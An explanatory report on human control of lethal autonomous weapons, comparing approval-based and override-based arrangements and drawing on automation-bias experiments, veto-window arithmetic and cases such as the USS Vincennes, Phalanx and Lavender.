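# Green-light and red-light arrangements for human control of lethal autonomous systems

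## Critical functions and the two ways a human can control them

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can find and attack a target without further human action once someone has switched it on. Armed forces already use a few weapons that can work this way, mainly automatic guns and missile batteries that defend ships and bases against rockets and shells. Government experts have met formally since 2017 to discuss limits on such weapons, and human control has been a core theme, according to *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

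While the weapon is operating, a person can control it in two ways. Under a green-light arrangement, the weapon acts only after a person approves the action. Under a red-light arrangement, it acts unless a person overrides it.

### Selecting and engaging a target

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the deletion of "human", but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is much the same. The definition may change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an updated directive.

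The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2018) refers to weapons with autonomy in their "critical functions of selecting and attacking targets", and includes some existing weapons in this category. Attacking a target, also called engaging it, means applying force to it. A weapon that flies, navigates and avoids obstacles by itself is not autonomous in this sense if a person picks the target and fires.

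This condition is widely accepted. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini found it, in slightly different wording, in texts from the Defense Department, the Red Cross and the groups that campaign for a ban. A recent reference entry, *Warfare* (2026), uses the condition too. Britain was for some time the exception. Its Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard that defers the whole subject to an undetermined future. A House of Lords committee said this definition was out of step with everyone else's. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark told the British Parliament that disputes over broad and narrow definitions had often frustrated progress in the international talks.

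"Select" also needs a careful definition, because a commander always chooses something. The Defense Department counts a choice as selection only if it identifies particular targets. An operator who marks one formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, even if the missile later determines which tank in the formation to hit. An operator who orders a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has not selected a target, because a person or machine still has to choose which tanks of that model to attack.

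### One engagement, from detection to strike

Soldiers call the steps that lead to an attack a "detect-to-engage" sequence or a "kill chain". The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) lists its functions: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking them, timing the shot, and guiding the weapon on its final approach. The American military eventually built systems that automated all of these functions together.

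Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. It is instructed to attack truck-mounted rocket launchers along ten kilometres of road for no more than two hours. Nobody has yet selected a target in the American sense, because the instructions describe only a type of vehicle.

Twenty minutes into the flight, the drone's infrared camera detects a warm shape moving along the road. The software tracks the shape, compares its outline with stored examples and labels it a rocket launcher. It gives the same label, with less confidence, to another warm shape parked under trees, so the software ranks the moving vehicle first and nominates it as the target. If no person has a say in the nomination, it is also the selection. The drone turns in, dives, corrects its path on the way down and explodes.

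Most of this sequence can go wrong without hurting anyone. If the truck is really a timber lorry, the only result is a wrong label on a screen, as long as a person must still act on that label. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that when software whose workings users cannot inspect behaves unpredictably, a human who must decide on the next step still has a chance to limit or avoid the damage, but that when the system has authority over the engagement itself, the result may be a mistaken attack that nobody could have foreseen. The two critical functions are called critical because an error in them, or an earlier error that passes through them, ends in the use of force.

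### What happens if the human does nothing

Under a green-light arrangement, the nomination appears on a remote operator's screen with a picture and a position, and the drone keeps circling. The operator looks at the picture and approves the truck as a target. The drone moves into position to attack, a second prompt appears, and the operator approves the dive. If the operator leaves either prompt unanswered, the drone circles until its two hours are up without attacking.

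Under a red-light arrangement, the same nomination appears on the same screen, and the drone begins its approach at once. Suppose it starts to dive 20 seconds later and can still pull up for another 6 seconds. An operator who sees a timber lorry can stop the attack by pressing a button at any time in those 26 seconds. If the operator does not press it, the drone hits the vehicle. The veto window is the time between the moment the operator can see which target the drone has nominated and the last moment the attack can be stopped. If the picture arrives late, this window is shorter than the drone's own countdown. A 4-second delay on the radio link, for example, would leave 22 seconds. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a weapon of this type, whose operator has very little time to override it, and asks whether a human controls it at all.

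If the operator is alert, has enough time and judges correctly, both arrangements lead the drone to attack a real launcher and not a lorry. They differ only when the operator sends no command, in which case a red-light drone attacks and a green-light drone does not. The operator may be dead, busy with another screen or unsure, or the enemy may have jammed the radio. Unless the designers made a lost link count as a stop command, jamming also turns a red-light drone into an off-the-loop system, which no human can direct or stop, for the rest of its flight.

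Both arrangements concern only what people do during the mission, but people also control a weapon through decisions they make beforehand. UNIDIR distinguishes control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment in which forces use it, and control through human-machine interaction during use. In the example, the list of permitted vehicle types is one of the weapon's parameters, and choosing an empty stretch of road would be control over the environment. Only the prompts and the override button involve interaction during use. A red-light weapon tightly restricted in these ways may well be less dangerous than a green-light weapon that moves freely through a city.

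### Five levels of control

The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a finer scale, with five levels of human control over selecting and attacking targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopted it with small changes to levels 4 and 5. The table shows their version and adds what happens at each level if the human gives no input once the weapon is active.

| Level | What the program does | What the human does | If the human does nothing |
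|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in the critical functions | Selects the target and starts the attack | No attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | No attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | No attack |
| 4 | Selects and engages targets | Supervises, and can override a choice or abort the attack | Attack |
| 5 | Selects targets and starts the attack | Sets the mission's goals at planning or activation | Attack |

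Human control decreases in even steps from one level to the next, but the last column changes only once, between levels 3 and 4. The green-light arrangement is at level 3 and the red-light arrangement is at level 4, which Sharkey himself objected to. In connection with level 4, Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, three defensive systems that shoot down incoming projectiles.

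Level 3 only partly matches a green-light arrangement. It requires one approval at some point before the attack, while a full green-light arrangement requires separate approvals for selection and engagement. The difference matters when time passes between the two. Suppose the operator approves the truck as a target, and during the four minutes the drone needs to get into position, the truck drives into a village and stops beside a market. Under level 3, the early approval would be enough, and the drone would dive. A full green-light arrangement would prompt the operator again, with the market visible in the image. When selection and attack are seconds apart, the two approvals merge into one and the distinction matters little in practice.

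The U.S. Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The machine may still find and rank candidate targets, decide when to fire, and steer itself to the target. A "fire and forget" missile qualifies, although nobody approves anything after launch. Unlike level 3, this category depends on who selects the target rather than on whether someone approves the attack beforehand. In a full green-light arrangement, a human both selects the target and approves the attack.

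A drone that always waits for approval is not acting as an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because an operator intervenes. But the definition depends on what a weapon *can* do, and the directive recognises weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A green-light arrangement is best understood as a restriction on a machine that could attack without approval. For some weapons, moving from green light to red light may only require changing a setting.

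### Older names for the same distinction

The terms "green-light" and "red-light" are borrowed from traffic signals, and official documents mostly use other words. The most common pair in public debate is "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines a system with a human in the loop as one that can select targets and apply force only with human authorisation, which is the green-light arrangement. It defines a system with a human on the loop as one that can do so without authorisation but is supervised by a human who can override it, which is the red-light arrangement. A system with its human "out of the loop" operates without human authorisation or supervision, and corresponds to level 5.

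Just Security equates "in the loop" roughly with the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" and says "on the loop" is closest to "operator-supervised". The second match is better. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, which is effectively a red-light arrangement with a condition about timing. The first match is only rough because a semi-autonomous weapon, such as a "fire and forget" missile, can go through its last steps with no one approving them. Just Security also complains that people use these expressions interchangeably, which confuses what they mean in practice. Defining the arrangements by what the weapon does when the human gives no signal avoids some of that confusion, because a designer or an inspector can check this on the machine.

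Engineers made the same distinction long before anyone applied it to autonomous weapons. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, described management by consent, where the automation acts only after the pilot agrees, and management by exception, where it acts unless the pilot objects. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-step scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the fifth step, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the sixth, the human has a chance to stop the action before it happens. The same logic applies to weapons, but the stakes are higher because an explosion can't be reversed, whereas a pilot who misses the chance to object to a new heading can usually turn the aircraft back.

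### Meaningful human control

All these schemes specify where in the process a human decides, but none guarantees that the decision gives the human meaningful control. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" to the centre of the debate with a series of papers from 2013 on, arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, derive the requirement from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense. The first premise counts against off-the-loop systems. The second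 also applies to green-light arrangements, because an operator can follow the procedure by approving every prompt without understanding it. Many states have welcomed the phrase, partly because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini observe, it is ambiguous enough for governments with different positions to share, but even its supporters disagree about what it requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control must catch the machine's failures before they lead to unlawful attacks, keep someone answerable for what the weapon does, and ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

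## How approval works in the green-light arrangement

In a full green-light arrangement, a human operator decides both what to attack and whether to attack it now. The operator needs different information for each decision, and approval often fails because some of that information is missing or the operator has no time to use it.

### From nomination to strike

When the drone circling over a road in search of rocket launchers nominates a target, the operator needs to know what the drone is searching for and how old the picture is. The age matters because a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres during a 4-second delay on the radio link.

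The display then shows the grounds for the nomination. A bare score such as "launcher, 90 per cent" gives the operator nothing to check. A more useful display marks which parts of the outline match a launcher and which don't, and lists the next most likely label, perhaps "timber lorry". The operator should also know how often the software confuses the two, and in what weather. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) warn in *What is Human in Judgment?* that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

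To approve the selection, the operator must judge whether this vehicle is a launcher and whether orders permit an attack on it. The operator cannot answer the second question from the drone's camera feed. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller on that plane who was talking to the F-15s did not know they had been cleared. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former U.S. Navy fighter pilot, discusses the case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

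Before approving the engagement, the operator has to check who is close enough to be hurt, whether this is still the same truck, and whether the drone can still break off its dive. The approval should lapse if the situation changes, for example if the truck stops beside a market, the drone loses track of it, or headquarters cancels the target. The drone then goes back to waiting. The weak point of this safeguard is that the software usually has to detect the change, and a program that mistook a timber lorry for a launcher may also miss the people standing next to it. An expiry time is cruder but more dependable, because it works even if the software misinterprets the scene.

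| Stage | What the operator must know | If the radio link fails at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | What the drone is looking for, and the age of the picture | The drone keeps circling |
| Grounds | What the label rests on, and how often the software is wrong | The drone keeps circling |
| Approval of the selection | Whether this vehicle is a permitted target | The drone may follow the vehicle but does not attack |
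| Approval of the engagement | Who is nearby, and whether the drone can still break off | No attack |
| Dive | Whether anything has changed | The drone attacks or pulls up, depending on its design |

If the link drops before the operator approves an engagement, the force loses only the mission. Losing the link during the dive, after approval, is harder to design for. If the drone completes its attack, the operator has approved that attack but can no longer withdraw the approval, as with a "fire and forget" missile. If the drone is designed to pull up instead, an enemy with a jammer can protect any target at the last moment. Boardman and McNeish point out in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that where communications fail, people may have to exercise control in advance, for example by programming conditions for aborting. A drone that attacks targets the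 operator hasn't approved whenever its link drops is no longer in a green-light arrangement, even if it waits for approval when the link is working.

Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, describe six conditions for human control. The person needs freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. All six are matters of degree. A screen with an "approve" and a "reject" button gives the person the first two and perhaps none of the others. When people lack the time, understanding or ability to affect the outcome, Boardman and McNeish call this an illusion of control. Diplomats have begun to call it "nominal human control".

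### Narrow and broad approvals

A force can loosen this procedure by requiring one approval instead of two, letting the operator approve a group of targets together, or letting an approval remain valid indefinitely.

Dropping the second approval matters less for a fixed target, such as a bridge, than for a moving one, such as a truck. Specialists and lawyers may spend days or weeks preparing an attack on a fixed target, and Cummings argues in Technology and Society that human control over such an attack is probably most meaningful when a senior official gives the target final approval. Someone who could redirect the weapon at the last second would be under great stress and have little time to take in new information. But with a moving truck, the second approval is most valuable when there is the least time to give it.

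Approving targets as a group saves time but raises the chance of approving a wrong one. If the software labels each vehicle correctly 95 per cent of the time, an operator who trusts the labels has a 5 per cent chance of approving a wrong target when approving a single truck. If the operator approves a column of twelve trucks with one click, and the labelling errors are independent, the chance of approving at least one wrong target is about 46 per cent (1 − 0.95^12). In practice the errors are probably not independent. If the software mislabels any truck with a tarpaulin as a launcher, it may be wrong about the whole column.

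An operator who approves "these twelve trucks" is still approving an attack on particular targets, because all twelve were on the screen. If the operator approves "any launcher on this road in the next two hours", the drone may hit a vehicle that arrived after the operator stopped looking. Even if the button is marked "approve", an approval that can cover an object the operator had no chance to examine is a mission order rather than the approval of an attack.

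A closed list can also go out of date. If approval to attack the twelve trucks remains valid overnight, the list still identifies the trucks, but by morning nobody knows where they are parked or who is sleeping in them. The operator has then selected the targets without approving the attack that takes place. A time limit of a few minutes on each approval would require the operator to check again.

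### How approval becomes a formality

Even a narrow approval is worth little if the operator gives it automatically. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving the timber lorry. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by overlooking the market.

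Workload makes both errors more likely. Computers can produce nominations much faster than staff can study them. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a program called the Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had required more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. The comparison does not show how carefully anyone examined each target. Under a green-light arrangement, a backlog of nominations holds up attacks, which gives commanders a reason to press for faster approvals. Reviews can then become cursory even if the rules stay the same.

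More accurate software doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen two hundred correct nominations has little reason to study the next one closely.

### Experiments with people who check a machine's advice

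Cummings tested the problem when the U.S. Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. The designers had to decide whether the computer should recommend which missile to send to a newly discovered target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students a paper mock-up of the display, a grid of missiles and targets that showed how much time remained to redirect each missile. Each student solved one problem with the grid alone and one with symbols that ranked the candidate missiles. For half of the students, intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account made the recommended missile the wrong choice.

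The students decided faster with the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. It made no significant difference to their overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but they made significantly more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). This second comparison does not show how many of the mistakes they would have made anyway, and Cummings and Guerlain say their test does not establish cause and effect. They were worried enough to leave recommendations out of the next prototype, in which the operator chose from the computer's unranked list of missiles that could reach the target.

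The largest experiment used a task closer to approving a nomination. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had 10 seconds, or 7 in the harder rounds. After answering, most saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

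People with the least background in AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, but extensive knowledge seems to make them less willing. These figures show how often people deferred, not how often they were wrong to do so, because some of those who changed their answers were correcting a mistake.

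In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had also attended university. They counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer given by the AI, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The civilians did so in 9.0 per cent of rounds with AI advice, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

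The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when it had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain it. They cannot prove this, because the cadets were volunteers, took part three years after the civilians, and had done much better in the practice rounds.

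Both groups failed to follow correct advice in 44 to 45 per cent of the rounds, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as widespread aversion to algorithms. But the random assignment implies that the advice was right in about half of the rounds, so this figure would mean that participants ignored correct advice about nine times in ten, which is hard to accept. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

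The experiments may also understate automation bias in a real green-light arrangement, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. A drone operator usually sees the AI's label, such as "launcher", along with the picture and may never form an independent opinion.

A smaller study, Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested the effect of workload. Twelve people each supervised four simulated armed drones in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Chat messages occasionally cancelled a target, but the drones could still fire at it. Together, the participants wrongly destroyed one cancelled target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones. The busier sessions usually offered three opportunities for this mistake instead of two, which accounts for only a small part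 of the difference.

In three of the study's four versions, a person had to give the order to fire. In the fourth, the drones fired unless the person vetoed the strike. The number of wrongful strikes did not differ significantly between versions, but with only three people using each one, the study could have detected only a very large difference. There is stronger evidence in the study that a busy operator may still fire after learning, or being able to learn, that the reason for the attack no longer applies.

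### The USS *Vincennes*

People can also approve a wrongful attack because they trust their instruments too little. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner, but the crew judged it a hostile fighter and the captain approved the launch.

According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgment. The Navy's investigation made a narrower claim about the system, that its recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while men in the control room reported it descending towards the ship. On either account, information that should have stopped the attack was available. A warning against trusting computers too much would not have helped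 this crew, and might have made them more willing to dismiss what Aegis showed.

### Lavender and the reported 20-second reviews

The best-known claim about hasty approvals concerns Lavender, a decision aid that the Israeli military used during the war in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people decided whether to attack the suspects and carried out the strikes.

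In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

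The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues say that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

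Their explanation would only shift the problem to the commander's decision to accept a confidence threshold. A commander who accepts 90 per cent confidence agrees, before seeing any names, that about one in ten may be wrong. If the reviewer then only confirms that each name meets the threshold, the commander has in effect approved the names as a group. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to look for reasons to reject each name, which takes more than a few seconds.

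### Remedies and their effects

The most obvious remedy is a minimum review time. The software could lock the "approve" button for 60 seconds after a nomination appears, which would also limit each operator to 60 approvals an hour. None of the experiments described here tested such a lock. In the aircraft task, participants deferred about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. A fixed period, including the five-second decision window proposed in the United States, does not ensure that operators use the time to check the target. The crew of the *Vincennes* had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch, but still misidentified the plane.

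Requiring independent evidence has somewhat better support. The operator would have to consult a source that the software had not used, such as a second sensor or a report from a soldier nearby. A civilian study, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them contextual information did. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review, which found that designs were most effective against automation bias when they prompted people to question the output and verify it independently.

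The evidence must be independent, because a second reviewer who uses the same faulty map as the first is unlikely to catch its errors. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake.

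A related remedy could be to have the operator describe the vehicle from the drone's unlabelled picture before seeing the software's answer. This is at best a partial remedy, because the aircraft experiments used the same order and the civilians still adopted the software's advice in about 18 per cent of the rounds where it was wrong. The results from West Point suggest that training may also help, but experience alone does not guarantee fewer errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

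Limiting an operator's caseload addresses the cause of many rushed approvals. Cummings and Mitchell describe two overloaded participants. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, missed six, left one drone circling for nearly five minutes and sent another through a danger zone. Two people are too few to base a limit on, and the number of nominations an operator can review properly surely depends on the target. A launcher on an empty road takes less study than a man in a crowded street. A limit would also let some nominations expire before anyone had looked at them, and commanders would keep it only as long as they were willing to give up those attacks.

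## How override works in the red-light arrangement

A red-light weapon can attack without its operator's approval, so the operator has to spot wrong target nominations and cancel them before the weapon acts on them.

### From nomination to stop command

The drone over the road will attack a timber lorry that it has labelled a rocket launcher unless the operator stops it within 26 seconds. To do so, the operator must notice the nomination, understand that the vehicle is a lorry, decide to stop the attack and send the command, and the drone must receive the command and carry it out in time.

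An operator who is busy with another drone may not notice the nomination. One who does notice may see only a blurred outline and the word "launcher". The command may go to the wrong drone, or reach the right one when it is too low to climb. If each of the five steps in an override succeeds 98 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the override works about 90 per cent of the time (0.98^5), and one wrong nomination in ten still ends in an attack. Real failures tend to cluster, because a tired operator is worse at noticing, understanding and deciding. The overall success rate would therefore be somewhat better than 90 per cent, but most failures would occur in the worst shifts.

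Deciding to override can be the hardest step. Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, expect operators to hesitate because armed forces will have adopted these weapons for being faster and more accurate than people. The better a weapon's record, the more reason an operator who disagrees with it has to suspect their own judgment. Jensen and Sharp want armed forces to encourage justified overrides and to build weapons with a command path for them, because a commander cannot be accountable for the errors of a weapon they are unable to turn off.

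They also want to penalise people whose overrides prove both harmful and unjustified. This could easily increase the hesitation they hope to overcome, because an operator who wrongly stops an attack has taken an action that investigators can identify, while one who lets a wrong attack continue has only trusted an approved machine.

The Lieber Institute post illustrates the value of human judgment with a Soviet officer whose computer falsely warned of an incoming missile strike and rated the warning as highly reliable. He helped to prevent a nuclear launch by not reporting the warning. Had the Soviet system been set to launch unless someone objected, he would have needed to act quickly against his computer.

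Even an operator who does everything right cannot stop the drone if the radio link is broken. To guard against this, designers can have the control station send a signal every second and program the drone to break off after it misses three in a row. The drone then attacks only while somebody can probably still stop it. However, the drone takes about three seconds to recognise a broken link, so if the link fails just before the veto window ends, the drone recognises the failure too late to pull up. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* describes a broader rule in the 2012 version of the American directive. A weapon that could not complete an engagement as its operator intended had to end the engagement or ask the operator for further input, although asking helps only if the link still works.

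### The arithmetic of the veto window

A ship's crew sits close to its guns, so lack of time is usually a bigger problem than jamming. Suppose a ship's radar first detects an object 24 km away, heading straight for the ship. The object arrives in 80 seconds if it travels at 300 metres per second, or 30 seconds at 800 metres per second.

The operator gets only part of that time. Suppose the computer needs 5 seconds to track, classify and display the object, and the ship must launch its interceptor, which cannot be recalled, at least 15 seconds before impact. The veto window is the time left after subtracting these 20 seconds. If the operator takes 10 seconds of it to notice the symbol, read it, decide and press the button, only the rest is available for checking what the object is.

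| | Object at 300 m/s | Object at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from 24 km | 80 s | 30 s |
| Computer's processing time | −5 s | −5 s |
| Last safe moment to abort, before impact | −15 s | −15 s |
| **Veto window** | **60 s** | **10 s** |
| Operator's reaction time | −10 s | −10 s |
| Time left for checking | 50 s | 0 s |

With 50 seconds to decide, the operator can call the aircraft on the radio or ask another ship what its radar shows. If there is no time to check, the operator can only press the override button on reflex or leave it alone.

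The deductions stay the same however far away the object is, so halving the detection range cuts the window by more than half. If the radar first detects the slower object at 12 km, half the original distance, the window shrinks from 60 seconds to 20. For the faster object, the last safe moment to abort comes 5 seconds before it appears on the screen. At the original distance, an operator who needs 10 seconds for each object can deal with six slow ones arriving together, but only one fast one.

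All of this assumes that the ship holds its fire until the last safe moment. If it launches as soon as the computer has classified the object, the operator has no veto window unless the interceptor can turn away or destroy itself in flight. Holding fire gives the captain a usable veto but reduces the ship's protection, because an interceptor launched at the last moment leaves no time for a second shot if it misses.

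Some weapons fire too quickly for a person to override a single shot. Germany has developed a protection system for armoured vehicles that launches fragmentation grenades at incoming missiles in less than 400 milliseconds. In a laboratory, a person waiting for a light to come on needs roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds just to press a button, with nothing to identify or decide. The crew can switch the system off, for instance when their own infantry are walking beside the vehicle, but that decision covers a period of time rather than any particular attack.

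### How crews supervise Phalanx and Aegis

Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. The crew sets limits on what it may engage, switches the mode on and then watches. Aegis is the combat system of a whole warship. It links radar, computers and weapons, and its current radar can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once.

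*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) explains that air defence systems generally have two modes. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system detects and fires on targets within programmed limits while the operator supervises and can abort. Aegis can also run automatically in some circumstances. A crew can therefore move from a green-light to a red-light arrangement during a watch without changing equipment or operators.

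Governments do not always make clear which mode they are talking about. In 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the Ministry of Defence, told the British Parliament that even with defensive systems such as Phalanx a human had to authorise the release of weapons. This is true of manual mode, but it is true of automatic mode only if switching the mode on counts as authorising every shot that follows. The developers of India's ballistic missile defence system said more directly that the system might need a human only to abort an interception.

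### How the operator's role has shrunk

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. They found that successive upgrades had moved operators from active control to passive supervision, usually in small steps. In automatic mode, five of the short-range systems, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. The longer-range Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. An operator who needed ten seconds to override, as in the worked example, would be too late to stop the Goalkeeper from opening fire.

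Bode and Watts describe the operator's remaining task as minimal and yet "impossibly complex". The computer does the routine work, and the operator has to recognise the rare case when it is wrong. The operator must do this without having followed how the computer reached its answer, and in less time than would be allowed for an easier decision.

They also argue that at machine speed a requirement for human approval can turn into a veto with a time limit. This describes well what may happen to the decision. If the computer has already picked the target and the crew expects to fire, approval becomes routine and the operator needs a reason to refuse. The claim is not literally true, however, because a system that waits for approval does not fire if the operator freezes.

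The shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in January 2020, which killed 176 people, seems to fit this pattern. According to Iranian officials, a Tor-M1 missile unit had received repeated warnings that cruise missiles were on their way, and its operator mistook the plane for one. He had about ten seconds to decide. He tried to get permission to fire but could not reach his superiors, and he fired without it.

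Bode and Watts conclude from such cases that decades of air defence have created an unspoken norm, under which armed forces accept a much reduced human role while diplomats are still debating what human control should mean. Their catalogue supports part of this. It draws on manufacturers' brochures, official fact sheets and press reports, so it shows roughly what the systems can do. It doesn't show how often crews use automatic mode because, as Bode and Watts acknowledge, the rules of engagement are mostly secret. Their detailed cases are all disasters, and they don't count the engagements that went well. The study makes a strong case that supervision can become meaningless, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

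The same question now arises for weapons that search for targets. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* observes that militaries usually operate loitering munitions with human approval, but that some appear able to attack without it. A military used to six-second supervision on its ships may more readily accept similar supervision for a drone.

### Staying alert when almost nothing happens

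A long veto window does not help an operator whose attention has drifted. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported experiments prompted by wartime radar operators who missed signals during long watches. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps, and had to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

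Unlike Mackworth's dial, a red-light display can sound an alarm at every nomination. The alarm makes the nomination easier to notice but doesn't help the operator tell whether the nomination is wrong.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied a situation closer to this one in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their volunteers flew a simple simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and had to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. The difference vanished when the gauges were their only task, which suggests that a supervisor with a single job may do far better than one who also handles the radio and three other screens. Neither experiment involved weapons or trained crews, so the figures don't apply directly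 to a warship.

UNIDIR considers it unreasonable to expect a supervisor to stay vigilant all the time. It also reports that the more reliable an automatic system is, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information, or able to take over, when it fails. This pattern is known as the automation conundrum. An expert whom UNIDIR interviewed described command centres where nothing happens for a long time until something suddenly does. At that point it is hard to catch up, even with a good interface.

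The remedies aim to give the operator something to do. UNIDIR reports suggestions from a British defence ministry think tank that operators search for specified objects or explore boundaries and anomalies on the screen. Messages could also prompt them to check the system's status. Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people keep track of changing situations, told UNIDIR that the tasks had to be meaningful. Clicking "still here" every five minutes shows only that the operator is present. UNIDIR gives no figures for how much these measures would help, and shorter watches may help as much.

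### What the interface must provide

According to UNIDIR, the design of an autonomous weapon and its interface must let the operator monitor the weapon's status ("observability"), understand how it behaves ("predictability"), and influence it ("directability"). A stop button provides only directability, so an operator who has nothing else can stop the weapon but doesn't know when to do so.

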